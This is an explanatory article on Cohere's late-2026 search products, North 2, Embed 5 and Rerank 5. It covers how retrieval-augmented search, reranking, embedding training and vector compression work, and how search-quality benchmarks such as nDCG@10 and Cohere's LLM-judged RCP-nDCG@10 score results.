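# Cohere's North 2, Embed 5 and Rerank 5

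## What Cohere released and how company search works

Cohere is a Toronto company that sells language models and search software to businesses and governments. Its founders, Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, are former computer science students at the University of Toronto, according to the university's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. The company was founded in 2019 and focuses less on consumer applications than OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). It charges developers for access to its models and sells North, a workplace AI platform. Its revenue reached $240 million in 2025, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reported that by the end of October 2026 Cohere had 300 customers, including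 Bell Canada, Fujitsu, PwC and the banks RBC and TD, and was raising money at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Many of its customers work in regulated industries, where firms often cannot send sensitive documents to a service they share with other companies.

Cohere released the three products within three weeks. Cohere's *Embed 5*, dated 30 September 2026, introduced a family of models that turn documents into searchable lists of numbers. Cohere's *North 2*, dated 5 October, announced a new version of the North platform, on which employees chat with AI models and run agents over company data. The first version dates from January 2025, according to Kerner (2026) in *Cohere's North 2 puts AI agents on a budget*. On 21 October Cohere released Rerank 5, a pair of models that put search results in order. North is a finished application, while Embed 5 and Rerank 5 are components that developers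 build into their own software. Each component comes in a Pro version for quality and a Fast version for speed.

Releasebot's *Cohere Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's own announcements, lists smaller updates in November. Embed 5 and Rerank 5 became available on 4 November through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. Cohere released North 2.1 on 13 November. On 16 November it announced video search for Compass, its search system, and was still recruiting customers to try the feature.

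### One question, from start to finish

Suppose someone at a bank asks North how much card provisions rose in the third quarter. Provisions are money a bank sets aside for loans it expects customers not to repay. The answer, $85 million, is in the last sentence of an internal note on credit quality. Cohere's sample code for Rerank 5 uses this question, the note and two decoys: a market update on commercial property and a third-quarter report on mortgages.

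A language model cannot answer from memory here because the note is private and was not in its training data. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds the relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Most of the work in RAG is finding the right text, and much of it happens long before anyone asks a question.

| Step | Cohere product | How often it runs |
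|---|---|---|
| Turn files into clean text | Parse | Once per document |
| Cut the text into chunks and store them in an index | Compass | Once per document |
| Turn each chunk into a vector | Embed 5 | Once per chunk |
| Turn the question into a vector | Embed 5 | Once per search |
| Find about 100 candidates | Compass | Once per search |
| Score every candidate against the question | Rerank 5 | Once per candidate, in every search |
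| Write the answer with citations | North, with a Cohere model or another | At least once per question |

Parse, a 2.3-billion-parameter model that was Cohere's newest in mid-September, turns complex documents such as PDFs into structured text and keeps the tables, captions and page boundaries. Compass connects the search steps and provides document search inside North. Cohere's *Compass is coming to the cloud* announced a private beta on 25 September for customers who want Cohere to run Compass for them. Paul Teyssier, a Cohere vice president, told Kerner that customers can replace North's language model, search and embedding component. Some documents can skip parsing because Embed 5 accepts images of pages as well as text.

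After parsing, software cuts the text into chunks, typically a few paragraphs each. A 200-page annual report covers hundreds of subjects, and a single index entry would represent all of them poorly. Chunking also reduces the amount of text the language model must process at the end. But if a cut falls between a table and the heading that gives its year, neither chunk contains the full fact.

Embed 5 then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The numbers mean little one by one; what counts is how close two lists are. Cohere illustrates this in its documentation with three phrases, "i love soup", "soup is my favorite" and "london is far away". The two about soup get a high similarity score, and either of them scores low against the one about London. The measure is cosine similarity:

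$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Software computes cosine similarity by multiplying two vectors number by number, adding up the results and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The developer also tells Embed 5 whether a text is a query or a document. The model handles the two differently because a short question rarely looks like the paragraph that answers it.

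When the bank employee presses enter, Embed 5 turns the question into a vector too, and the index returns the chunks whose vectors lie nearest. Keyword search is the older way to find candidates, and it remains a strong one. Its standard formula is BM25, which scores a document $D$ for a query $Q$ by adding up a contribution from each query word $t$:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

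Here $f(t,D)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length and $L$ is the average length in the collection. $\text{IDF}(t)$ is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer, so "provisions" gets a far larger weight than "how". The constants $k_1$ and $b$ are often set near 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, in a document of average length, the fraction equals 1 for one occurrence, about 1.4 for two and 1.96 for ten. It always stays below 2.2, so further repetition adds little to the score. The formula lowers the scores of long documents because they tend to contain more of every word.

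BM25 would find the credit-quality note easily because the note contains "card", "provisions" and "Q3". If the note instead said that the bank "set aside another $85 million for cardholders who fell behind", BM25 would have almost nothing to match, but the note's embedding would probably still be close to the question's. Embeddings, however, can blur exact strings such as part numbers or surnames. Many systems, including Compass, therefore use hybrid search, which runs both searches and merges the lists.

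Company search also differs from web search in that employees may have access to different documents. Compass checks permissions as it retrieves, so a document the employee isn't allowed to open is never a candidate, and the language model never receives its text.

The search now has perhaps 100 candidates in rough order, though the number can vary. In one test, Cohere had Rerank 5 reorder the top 100 results from BM25, and in another it started from a pool of 50. The reranker scores each candidate against the question, and the best few, five in both tests, go to the language model. The model writes its answer and attaches citations. Frosst described citations as part of every North response when the first version rolled out, according to TechBriefly's *cohere rolls out north for secure ai deployments* (2025). A citation doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, but it lets the employee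 open the note and find the $85 million there.

### Why the search takes two stages

Vector search and reranking both estimate how well a document fits a query. Running one after the other is useful because the two models work from different inputs.

An embedding model processes each document alone, before anyone asks a question. Most of the credit-quality note concerns loan losses, commercial real estate and office properties, and only its last sentence mentions cards. Embed 5 has to fit all of that into one vector of at most 2,048 numbers. The vector may well end up closer to questions about office loans, and the note could rank fortieth for a question about cards when it should rank first. A reranker processes the question and the note together, so it can connect "card provisions" in the question with the one relevant sentence. Engineers call these designs bi-encoders and cross-encoders,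 respectively. Cross-encoders are generally more accurate because they process the document with the question available, instead of relying on a vector computed earlier.

The drawback is that a reranker can't do any of this work in advance. Document vectors are already stored in the index, and comparing two vectors takes a couple of thousand multiplications. For each search, a reranker has to run a neural network over every word of the question and of each candidate. Cohere measured Rerank 5 Fast at about 187 documents per second on one Nvidia A100 chip, with 1,000 tokens per document. (A token is the unit of text that language models process and providers bill for, roughly three quarters of an English word.) At that rate, 100 candidates take about half a second. If a company sent a million chunks of that length to the reranker, it would wait an hour and a half for one answer, or more than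 four hours with Rerank 5 Pro, which has about a third of the throughput. More chips would shorten the wait, but the total amount of computation would stay the same.

The first search uses little computation per chunk to narrow a million chunks to 100, and the reranker uses more to sort those 100. Because a reranker only reorders what it receives, no improvement in Rerank 5 can recover a chunk that the first search left out. If the credit-quality note ranks 101st in the first search, it won't appear in the results. A longer candidate list lowers that risk but proportionally increases the computation needed for every search.

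The division also affects upgrades. Vectors from different embedding models generally can't be compared, so a company that changes its embedding model has to process its whole collection again. Embed 5 Pro and Fast are an exception because Cohere trained them to produce compatible vectors. Cohere recommends Pro for documents, since nobody is waiting while they are processed, and Fast for queries. A reranker stores nothing and works from the raw text during the search, so a developer can move from Rerank 4 to Rerank 5 by changing the model's name in the code.

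### What changes when an agent does the searching

The bank employee's question needed one search, but much of what companies now want from AI takes many searches, which agents can carry out. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search and deciding each next step itself. If asked why card provisions rose over the past six quarters, it might look up each quarter, find that several notes mention late payments, search for those, and then check whether the bank changed its lending rules.

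Every search adds text, and the text accumulates. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around it sends the whole conversation again each time, including all earlier search results. If each search returns $r$ tokens and the agent makes $n$ searches, the model processes

$$r+2r+\dots+nr=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,r$$

tokens of search results in total. With five results of 1,000 tokens each, one search costs 5,000 tokens. Ten searches cost 275,000, not 50,000, because the results of the first search pass through the model ten times. The bill usually grows more slowly than this count, since many providers charge less for text that they have recently processed and kept in a cache. Even so, an irrelevant document that slips into an early search is something the customer keeps paying for until the task ends.

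An employee will hardly notice a one-second search, but an agent that makes thirty in a row spends half a minute on search alone. Cohere aims the Fast versions of both models at this kind of use.

Cohere tested whether better ranking helps an agent, since having the right document in the top five can save a further search. The agent used GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with search as its only tool and five results per search. It was given 50 questions from each of 17 datasets. According to Cohere's announcement, as reproduced by Releasebot, it answered 46% correctly with BM25 alone and 49% when Rerank 5 Pro reordered the top 100 results. This suggests a modest improvement, but its size is uncertain. Cohere gives no margin of error, and with 850 questions each percentage has a sampling error of nearly two points.

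Cohere's figures imply that reordering also cut the token count by only about 1%, which makes sense because the agent still received five results per search, though better ones. The larger savings in that test came from Context Focus, a Rerank 5 option that returns only the relevant passages of each document.

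## How search quality is scored

Most of the figures Cohere published for Embed 5 and Rerank 5 measure how well a model orders search results. The standard score for this is nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Cohere used its own variant, RCP-nDCG@10, for Rerank 5's headline results. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and vendors usually multiply them by 100.

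Both scores require a test collection, which Elastic's *evaluating search relevance part 1* divides into documents, queries, and relevance judgments. Each judgment records how relevant a document is to a query. Engineers also call the judgments qrels or labels.

### From a ranked list to a number

Every document gets a gain $G$ for each query. In the simplest collections the gain is 1 for a relevant document and 0 for any other. The score adds up the gains of the first ten results and discounts each one by its rank $r$:

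$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{r=1}^{10}\frac{G(d_r)}{\log_2(r+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{DCG@10 of the ideal order}}$$

In discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a relevant document counts in full at rank 1, half at rank 3, and a bit less than a third at rank 10. The ranking's DCG is then divided by the DCG of the ideal order, which puts the documents with the highest gains first, so a query with only two relevant documents can still reach 1. A benchmark's score is the average over all its queries.

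For the bank employee's question about card provisions, the labels might mark two documents as relevant, the credit-quality note and a set of board slides. If a search returns the note first and the slides third, its DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The ideal order, with the two documents at ranks 1 and 2, has a DCG of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so the search's score is 1.5 / 1.631 = 0.92.

Now suppose that the document at rank 2 is the transcript of an earnings call, which also gives the $85 million figure, and that nobody ever labelled it. The search did everything right and deserves 1.0, but the usual practice is to give unlabelled documents a gain of 0. A second search that misses the transcript altogether can then come out ahead:

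| First three results | Score with the existing labels | Score with the transcript labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Note, transcript, slides | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Note, slides, mortgage report | 1.00 | 0.77 |

### The benchmarks in Cohere's tests

Cohere's headline results for Rerank 5 come from four public benchmarks, each a bundle of test collections.

BEIR, a benchmark from 2021, was designed to test search models on subjects they weren't trained for. Its tasks include question answering, fact-checking, biomedical search and finding duplicate questions. Elastic notes that it uses nDCG@10 as its single statistic. NanoBEIR is a smaller version with 13 datasets of about 50 queries each.

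BRIGHT has 12 tasks that test searches in which the relevant document may share few words with the question, or even seem to be about a different subject. For a math problem, for example, a relevant document might be another problem solved using the same theorem.

ViDoRe V3 consists of pages from business, government and educational documents, many with tables and charts. Its eight public collections contain 2,419 questions, and human annotators graded the pages on a three-point scale.

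The name nanoMTEB suggests a smaller version of MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Cohere's launch post for Rerank 5, as reproduced by Releasebot, gives the number of datasets (13) but not their names.

### Why judgments are missing

A collection of 100,000 documents and 50 queries has five million query-document pairs, far more than people can read. Organizers therefore usually have assessors label only a pool of the top results from several search systems. A later system that finds a good document outside the pool gets no credit for it. This problem tends to grow as a benchmark ages, because newer models find good documents that older ones missed.

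The classic study of how missing relevance judgments affect scores is *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, published by Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees in 2004. They started with fairly thoroughly judged collections, removed more and more of the judgments, and scored the same systems again. The measures then in common use became unreliable when many judgments were missing. Buckley and Voorhees proposed a measure called bpref, which ignores unjudged documents and measures how often a document judged irrelevant ranks above one judged relevant. Bpref was more robust, but benchmarks like BEIR usually use nDCG@10, which is still affected by missing judgments.

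In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues at Cohere had 46 paid annotators grade 2,268 documents that rerankers had placed in their top five. The annotators, who did not know the existing labels, judged 27.8% of the documents without a positive label to be useful and 37.5% of those with one to be not useful. So the labels miss some useful documents and also contain false positives. These shares probably overstate the errors for a typical query, since the researchers mostly chose queries on which the old and new metrics disagreed about which reranker was better.

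Coarse labels also make good models hard to tell apart. If a query has one labelled document and every reranker puts it first, they all score 1 and the query doesn't help rank them. Schmidt and colleagues compared 14 rerankers and found that on 45.6% of NanoBEIR queries, all of them scored 1, all scored 0, or at least half of the pairs of rerankers tied. On BRIGHT, the share was 30.7%.

### Language models as judges

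A language model can label a few hundred documents per query for less money than any team of human assessors. Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2024 that such labels can be about as accurate as those of human labellers. More recently, researchers have tried combining or cross-checking judges. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues (2025) split the work between people and a model to make better use of a small number of human labels, and Minjeong Ban and colleagues (2026) had several model agents debate how to fill in labels missing from benchmarks.

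Ian Soboroff of NIST, the US standards institute that runs the TREC search evaluations, argued against the whole approach in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2025). One of his objections is that if a model's labels count as the truth, a search system that orders documents better than the model will lose points wherever the two differ. Many rerankers are also trained on the preferences of large language models, and an LLM judge may favor them whether or not people would like the results. LLM judgments are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

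These objections apply to Cohere's metric too, which relies on a language model for every label.

### How RCP-nDCG@10 works

Cohere says it designed RCP-nDCG@10 to address the limitations of ordinary nDCG when judgments are incomplete. RCP stands for "rubric-calibrated preferences". The method keeps the nDCG formula but replaces the gains. Schmidt and colleagues published the full definition in September 2026, along with the code, the model's judgments and 7,080 human grades.

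The method combines two kinds of judgment. A judge who compares documents for the same query can separate even close candidates, but the results can't be used to compare those documents with documents for another query. Yes-or-no questions have the same meaning for every query, but many documents will get identical answers.

The method starts with a pool of 150 documents per query. Three search systems each rank the collection: Cohere's older Embed v4, an open model called Octen-Embedding-8B, and BM25. A document's place in the combined list depends on the sum of $1/(60+\text{rank})$ over the three rankings. If a document has a positive human label but the three systems missed it, it replaces one at the bottom of the pool.

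Next comes a tournament. The judge, in most tests Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, receives ten documents at a time and scores each from −5 to +5. The software keeps only the differences between scores and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them, which is similar to the rating systems used in chess. The probability that document $i$ beats document $k$ is

$$P(i\succ k)=\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_k),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

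where $\theta$ is a document's strength. Early rounds mix the documents at random, and later ones concentrate on neighbors whose order is still uncertain, with more weight on the top of the list. The result is a fine-grained order for each query. Adding 5 to every strength would change none of the probabilities, though, so a strength of 2 for one query can't be compared with a 2 for another.

The judge then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document. It does so six or seven times per document on average, with different documents alongside. On NanoBEIR the questions came out in the intended order of difficulty:

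| What the judge checks | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The topic is clearly related to the query | −2.57 |
| The document has specific, useful information | −2.00 |
| It discusses the particular entity or detail in the query | −0.25 |
| It answers the main question directly | 0.71 |
| It treats the topic in depth | 4.12 |

To join the two sets of judgments, the researchers borrowed item response theory from exam scoring. Students who sat different exams can still go on one scale if the exams had some questions in common. Here the documents are the students and the five criteria are the common questions. For document $i$ and query $j$, the probability of passing criterion $c$ is

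$$P(\text{pass})=\sigma\big(\gamma_c(\tau_j\theta_i+\alpha_j-\beta_c)\big)$$

Each criterion has a difficulty $\beta_c$ and a sharpness $\gamma_c$, which are the same for all queries. Each query has its own shift $\alpha_j$ and stretch $\tau_j$, which the software chooses so that the tournament strengths fit the judge's yes-or-no answers. The stretch varied about threefold between queries, so the same gap in tournament strength could mean a small difference in relevance for one query and a large one for another.

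Each document now has a strength on the common scale, $\tilde\theta=\tau_j\theta_i+\alpha_j$. Its gain is a weighted average of its chances of passing the five criteria:

$$g(\tilde\theta)=\frac{\sum_c\gamma_c\,\sigma\big(\gamma_c(\tilde\theta-\beta_c)\big)}{\sum_c\gamma_c}$$

On NanoBEIR, a document with a 50% chance of passing the topic criterion has a gain of 0.22, and one with a 50% chance of answering the question directly has a gain of 0.69. Only about 5% of the pool has a gain above 0.69. The judge would assign a gain to the earnings-call transcript, as it does to every document in the pool, whether or not a person had labelled it. The standard nDCG formula then turns the gains into a score.

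Scores tend to be higher under RCP-nDCG@10 than with human labels, partly because near misses get partial credit. On NanoBEIR, the highest reranker score was 74.7 under standard nDCG@10 and 87.2 under RCP-nDCG@10. An 82 on Cohere's metric therefore doesn't show better search quality than a 75 that another company reports on the standard one.

### How far to trust the new metric

Schmidt and colleagues tested Cohere's metric against human judgment in 311 comparisons. In each, three annotators graded the top five results from two rerankers for the same query, without knowing which reranker had returned which results. The researchers then checked whether Cohere's metric and the standard score picked the annotators' winner. Exactly one of the two did in 185 comparisons, and it was Cohere's in 72.4% of those. Chance would give about 53%, because the standard score rates the two rerankers equal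 more often.

The RCP gains also separated individual documents better than the old labels did. When annotators found one document useful and another not, the useful one had the higher RCP gain 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the old labels, counting ties as half. This is good evidence that the new labels are closer to human opinion, but it is somewhat circular because the annotators' questions were deliberately similar to the judge's rubric.

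NIST's grades for the TREC Deep Learning tests of 2019 and 2020 provide a more independent check on RCP-nDCG@10. Under those grades, 14 pairs of rerankers had statistically significant differences in 2019 and 37 did in 2020. RCP-nDCG@10 gave the same reranker the higher score in all 51 pairs. The researchers used a smaller Qwen model as the judge for this test, and repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

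The clearest sign that the judge may favor some models comes from the rankings of ZeroEntropy, a startup that trains its rerankers on the preferences of several language models. On NanoBEIR, its three models came last of the 14 under the human labels, but two of them came first and second under RCP-nDCG@10. In the NIST tests, Cohere's metric ranked ZeroEntropy's zerank-2 first in both years, while NIST's own grades ranked it 14th and 9th of 18 systems, although its distance from the leader wasn't statistically significant.

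Missing judgments explain part of the gap. NIST had never graded 8.9% of the passages in zerank-2's top ten, compared with 3.7% to 5.4% for other companies' systems that ranked above it. In 66 comparisons, Cohere's metric placed a ZeroEntropy model above its rival and the standard score did the reverse. Human annotators preferred the ZeroEntropy results in 78.8% of these, so most of the rise is probably deserved, but some favoritism remains possible. The results don't show a bias toward models from the judge's own family. Alibaba's Qwen3-Reranker-8B led under the old labels and fell to ninth place when a Qwen model was the judge.

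Cohere paid for the study, all the authors worked there at the time, and two of the 14 rerankers were Cohere's. According to the launch post on Releasebot, three of the metric's four authors were also key contributors to Rerank 5. These ties would matter most if Cohere had trained Rerank 5 on the same kind of labels. Schmidt and colleagues advise testing such models on other labels, because RCP-nDCG would give them credit for matching the signal they were trained on. The launch post doesn't describe Rerank 5's training data, so a reader can't rule out such training.

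The post also doesn't name the judge or the candidate pools behind Rerank 5's scores. A developer can still run Rerank 5 on the pools the researchers released for NanoBEIR and BRIGHT and compute the metric without calling a judge again. Developers can't do the same for nanoMTEB, which wasn't part of the study, unless Cohere publishes the list of datasets, the pools and the judgments.

### Embed 5 Fast against EmbeddingGemma 2

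Missing judgments are harder to deal with when the systems being compared are embedding models. Google released one such model, EmbeddingGemma 2, in the week after Embed 5. It covers text, images, audio and video. Dua and Schechter Vera (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, presented it as an open model for privacy-first uses. It outperformed models two to twelve times its size, according to its technical report, also titled *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026).

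In October 2026 Cohere reported that Embed 5 Fast beat EmbeddingGemma 2 on more than 95% of 163 datasets (at least 155). Google's claim was about quality for a given size, so both claims can be right. Random gaps in the labels are very unlikely to produce such a one-sided result. But a count of wins ignores margins, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of ten points.

A systematic gap in the labels could still bias the count, and the published version of RCP-nDCG@10 wouldn't necessarily fix that, because its labels cover only the 150 documents in each pool. A reranker ranks only documents in the pool, but an embedding model searches the whole collection and can return documents the judge hasn't assessed. Cohere's Embed v4 also helped to choose the pool. If Embed 5 finds similar documents to its predecessor, it would have fewer unlabelled results than Google's model. A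 fair test would have to add both models' top results to the pool and judge them too.

### When the reader is a language model

Even with perfect labels, nDCG@10 models a reader who starts at the top of a list and gradually loses interest. In RAG, the reader is a language model that receives a handful of passages all at once. *Redefining RAG Evaluation*, a post on a personal blog, argues that ranking scores are unsuitable for RAG because the choice of passages matters and their order does not. That may go too far, since the order of a prompt can affect a model's answer, but there is no reason to expect the effect to follow nDCG's logarithmic discount.

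The metric's cutoff may also not match the number of results the agent receives. Cohere's agent received five results per search. If a query has ten equally relevant documents, ranks 6 to 10 make up 35% of the highest possible DCG@10, but the agent would not receive those results.

Repetition is a more serious problem. Suppose the employee asks how much card provisions rose and whether the bank has since changed its lending rules. Five documents that repeat the $85 million figure could score very well, but the model still couldn't answer the second half. RCP-nDCG@10 has the same weakness because it values each document by itself. Schmidt and colleagues found that in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need two separate facts, a redundant document about the first fact could rank above the one that supplied the second. The metric also measures whether a document seems relevant, not whether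 its contents are correct.

The blog post proposes a score that ignores the order of passages within the set, weights each passage by its usefulness, and penalizes a search more for missing a rare fact than for missing one that appears in many passages.

In Cohere's own agent test, trimming each document to its relevant passages raised the agent's accuracy from 49% to 58%, according to the launch post on Releasebot. Rerank 5 Pro ordered the results in both runs. For any given search, nDCG@10 would be the same with or without trimming, because the documents and their order don't change.

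## Embed 5: turning documents into vectors

Embed 5 succeeds Embed 4, which Cohere launched in April 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Embed 4 accepted up to 128,000 tokens of input, about the length of a 200-page document, and supported more than 100 languages. Cohere's *Announcing Embed Multimodal v4* also listed vectors that combine text and images. Embed 5 keeps all of these features. The main additions are a cheaper second model that shares an index with the first, a larger default vector and, according to Cohere, better search results.

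| | Embed 4 | Embed 5 Pro | Embed 5 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest input | 128K tokens | 128K tokens | 128K tokens |
| Numbers per vector (default) | 1,536 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Smaller sizes on offer | 256, 512, 1,024 | 256, 512, 768, 1,024, 1,536 | 256, 512, 768, 1,024, 1,536 |
| Price per million text tokens | $0.12 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

Cohere says Pro has about 2.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and Fast has about 1 billion. Command A+, the company's language model from May 2026, has 218 billion. Both Embed 5 models return one vector per input. A 128K-token contract and a one-line email each become 2,048 numbers, so the high input limit doesn't remove the need to split long documents into chunks.

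### How an embedding model learns

Cohere's documentation doesn't describe Embed 5's architecture or training, but most current embedding models are trained contrastively.

Developers usually start from a language model already trained on a lot of text. Its last layer produces one vector for each input token, and the developers add a step that combines these into a single vector, for example by averaging them. The combined vectors are poor at search because the model has not yet been trained to place questions close to their answers.

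The developers then collect millions of matching pairs, such as questions with the passages that answer them, or titles with their articles. The training software takes a batch of, say, 100 pairs and computes the similarity of every question to every document. Each question has one match in the batch and 99 documents that belong to other questions. The software adjusts the model's parameters to raise the similarity of the match and lower the other 99. The usual loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

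$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(q,\,d^{+})/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,\text{sim}(q,\,d_j)/T}}$$

where $q$ is the question's vector, $d^{+}$ is the vector of the matching document, and the sum runs over all $N$ documents in the batch, including the match. The temperature $T$, often around 0.05, controls how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose the match has a similarity of 0.7 and every other document has 0.5. With only one other document, the fraction is 0.98 and there is little left to improve. With 99 others it is 0.36, so the same vectors produce a much larger loss. This is one reason developers train with big batches.

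Random documents are also too easy as negatives. After very little training, the model already places a question about card provisions far from a canteen menu. Developers therefore add hard negatives, documents that seem relevant but don't answer the question, such as a report on mortgage provisions for the same quarter. Missing labels cause trouble here, as they do in the benchmarks. If nobody has labelled the earnings-call transcript as a second correct answer, it may be used as a negative, and training will push it away from the question it answers.

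### Text, images and whole pages

Contrastive training works for pictures too. OpenAI's CLIP (2021), which *jina-embeddings-v5-omni* (2026) cites as the start of this line of work, used pictures and their captions as the matching pairs. One network processed the pictures and another the captions. Training brought each picture's vector close to its caption's, so a typed query could find a photograph.

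Two separate networks can't combine a chart with the paragraph that explains it. Many newer models cut an image into small squares, convert each square into the kind of vector a language model uses for a token, and run the squares and words through one network. Whatever its internal design, Embed 5 accepts text and images in one input and returns a single vector for both. Cohere's sample code combines a photo of a cat with a sentence naming the breed. The bank could combine a chart of quarterly provisions with its caption, and a query that matches either would have a good chance of finding the pair.

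A developer can also send a PDF page as an image, which keeps table columns in place. Cohere's service shrinks any image above 2,458,624 pixels, or about 160 dots per inch for an A4 page. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch therefore loses almost three quarters of its pixels, which may blur small print. One request can hold up to 96 images and 20 MB in total.

CloudPrice's *Cohere Embed 4*, a price listing that also covers the newer models, gives Embed 5 image prices of $0.50 per million tokens for Pro and $0.40 for Fast, four to five times the text prices. Oracle's *Cohere Embed 4 (New)* lists a 512 by 512 pixel image as about 1,610 tokens for Embed 4. If the token count were the same for Embed 5 Pro, that image would cost $0.0008 to embed, as much as 13 text chunks of 500 tokens each. An image of a full page has several times as many pixels and would probably cost more.

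Cohere presents embedding page images as a way to avoid complex text extraction altogether, which is plausible for vector search. A company that wants hybrid search or reranking still has to extract the text, because BM25 can only match words and Rerank 5 works from text.

### One index for two models

Separately trained models produce incompatible vectors, even at the same size and quality, because of how they learn. The loss above depends only on similarities, and similarities stay the same when every vector turns by the same angle. For any rotation $R$,

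$$(Ra)\cdot(Rb)=a\cdot b$$

Training doesn't favor any particular orientation of the vectors, so each model ends up with its own, which depends on random starting values. Say that model A gives a question the vector (1, 0) and the right document (0.9, 0.44), for a similarity of 0.9. Model B's vectors have the same relations to each other but are all rotated by 90 degrees, so its vector for the document is (−0.44, 0.9). The similarity between A's question and B's document is −0.44, so the right document would rank near the bottom. Real models differ by more than a rotation, which makes the mismatch worse.

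To make two models compatible, developers have to tie the second model's vectors to the first model's. One way is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the output of a larger one (the teacher). *jina-embeddings-v5-text* (2026), a paper on a competing model that combines distillation with contrastive training, reviews earlier work of two kinds. Some researchers trained the student to match the teacher's similarity scores. Others trained it to match the teacher's vectors directly, in one case through an extra layer that converts between the two spaces. For a shared index, matching the scores isn't enough, because a student could reproduce every score perfectly and still have all its vectors turned by 90 degrees. Matching the vectors fixes the orientation as well:

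$$L=\lVert f_{\text{student}}(x)-f_{\text{teacher}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Alternatively, developers can keep the large model's document vectors fixed and train the small model contrastively against them, so that it learns to place question vectors near the vectors of the right documents.

Cohere recommends using Fast for queries, which mainly saves time. The saving in money is trivial, since a million queries of 20 tokens each cost $2.40 with Pro and $1.60 with Fast. Companies that run the models on their own hardware gain a little more, because Fast has 1 billion parameters to Pro's 2.4 billion and needs less than half the computation.

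Some loss of quality is likely, because a Fast query vector will rarely match a Pro document vector quite as well as a Pro query vector would. Neither Cohere's model documentation nor its release notes give a figure for this loss. A customer can measure it by embedding a few hundred real queries with both models, running them against the same Pro index and comparing the results.

Voyage AI, a search-model developer owned by the database company MongoDB, sold this feature before Cohere did, in the Voyage 4 series it released earlier in 2026. MongoDB's *The Voyage 4 series now available* explained that previous generations needed the same model for queries and documents. It suggested voyage-4-large for documents and voyage-4-lite for queries, the same split Cohere now recommends. MongoDB called shared spaces an "industry-first capability", which is hard to check. The series also shows that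 models can share a space without having the same design. The large one is a mixture of experts, a network in which only some parts run for each token, while the smaller ones run in full every time.

### Making the vectors smaller

At full size, each vector has 2,048 four-byte numbers, or 8,192 bytes. The vectors for ten million chunks take up 82 GB. If each chunk has 500 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters, the vectors need about four times as much space as the text they represent. Search is fastest when the vectors are in a server's memory, which costs far more than disk space. Embed 5 offers two ways to shrink the vectors, and developers can combine them.

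One is to keep fewer numbers. Cutting an ordinary embedding in half can damage search badly, because the information is spread over the whole vector. Embed 5 produces Matryoshka embeddings, named after Russian nesting dolls, in which the first part of the vector works by itself. Aditya Kusupati and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. For each batch, the training software computes the loss several times, once for the full vector and once for each shorter version:

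$$L_{\text{total}}=\sum_{m}L\big(q_{1:m},\,d_{1:m}\big)$$

Here $q_{1:m}$ stands for the first $m$ numbers of the question's vector. If Cohere trained on the six sizes it sells, the first 256 numbers count in all six terms of the sum and the last 512 count in only one. Training therefore puts the broad distinctions in the early numbers and the finer ones in the later numbers. A customer who has stored full vectors can later keep just the first 256 numbers of each without paying to embed anything again.

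The other way is to store each number less precisely. With int8 output, each number becomes one of 256 levels and takes one byte. Binary output keeps only the sign, so 0.031, −0.012 and 0.004 become 1, 0 and 1. Each number then takes a single bit. Computers compare binary vectors very quickly by counting the positions where they differ. If $h$ of $n$ positions differ, and 1 and 0 stand for +1 and −1, the cosine similarity is

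$$\text{sim}=1-\frac{2h}{n}$$

so two vectors of 256 bits that differ in 64 places have a similarity of 0.5. Ten million chunks take up the following space:

| Numbers per vector | 4-byte numbers | int8 | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 81.9 GB | 20.5 GB | 2.6 GB |
| 1,024 | 41.0 GB | 10.2 GB | 1.3 GB |
| 256 | 10.2 GB | 2.6 GB | 0.32 GB |

The smallest version takes up 1/256 as much space as the largest and would fit in the memory of a cheap phone. In practice the saving is smaller, because many vector databases also store links between neighboring vectors to speed up the search. With 32 four-byte links per vector, a common setting, the links take up 1.3 GB, four times as much as the smallest vectors.

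Cohere's documentation lists the formats but not how much search quality each one loses. Jina AI has a competing model whose vectors can be cut from 1,024 numbers to 32. Its launch post, also titled *jina-embeddings-v5-text*, describes these vectors as robust to both truncation and binary output. That is encouraging for the technique, but it doesn't measure the loss in Embed 5. Some loss is unavoidable in the most compressed format. Two 256-bit vectors can differ in 0 to 256 places, which allows only 257 possible scores, so many of ten million chunks will tie.

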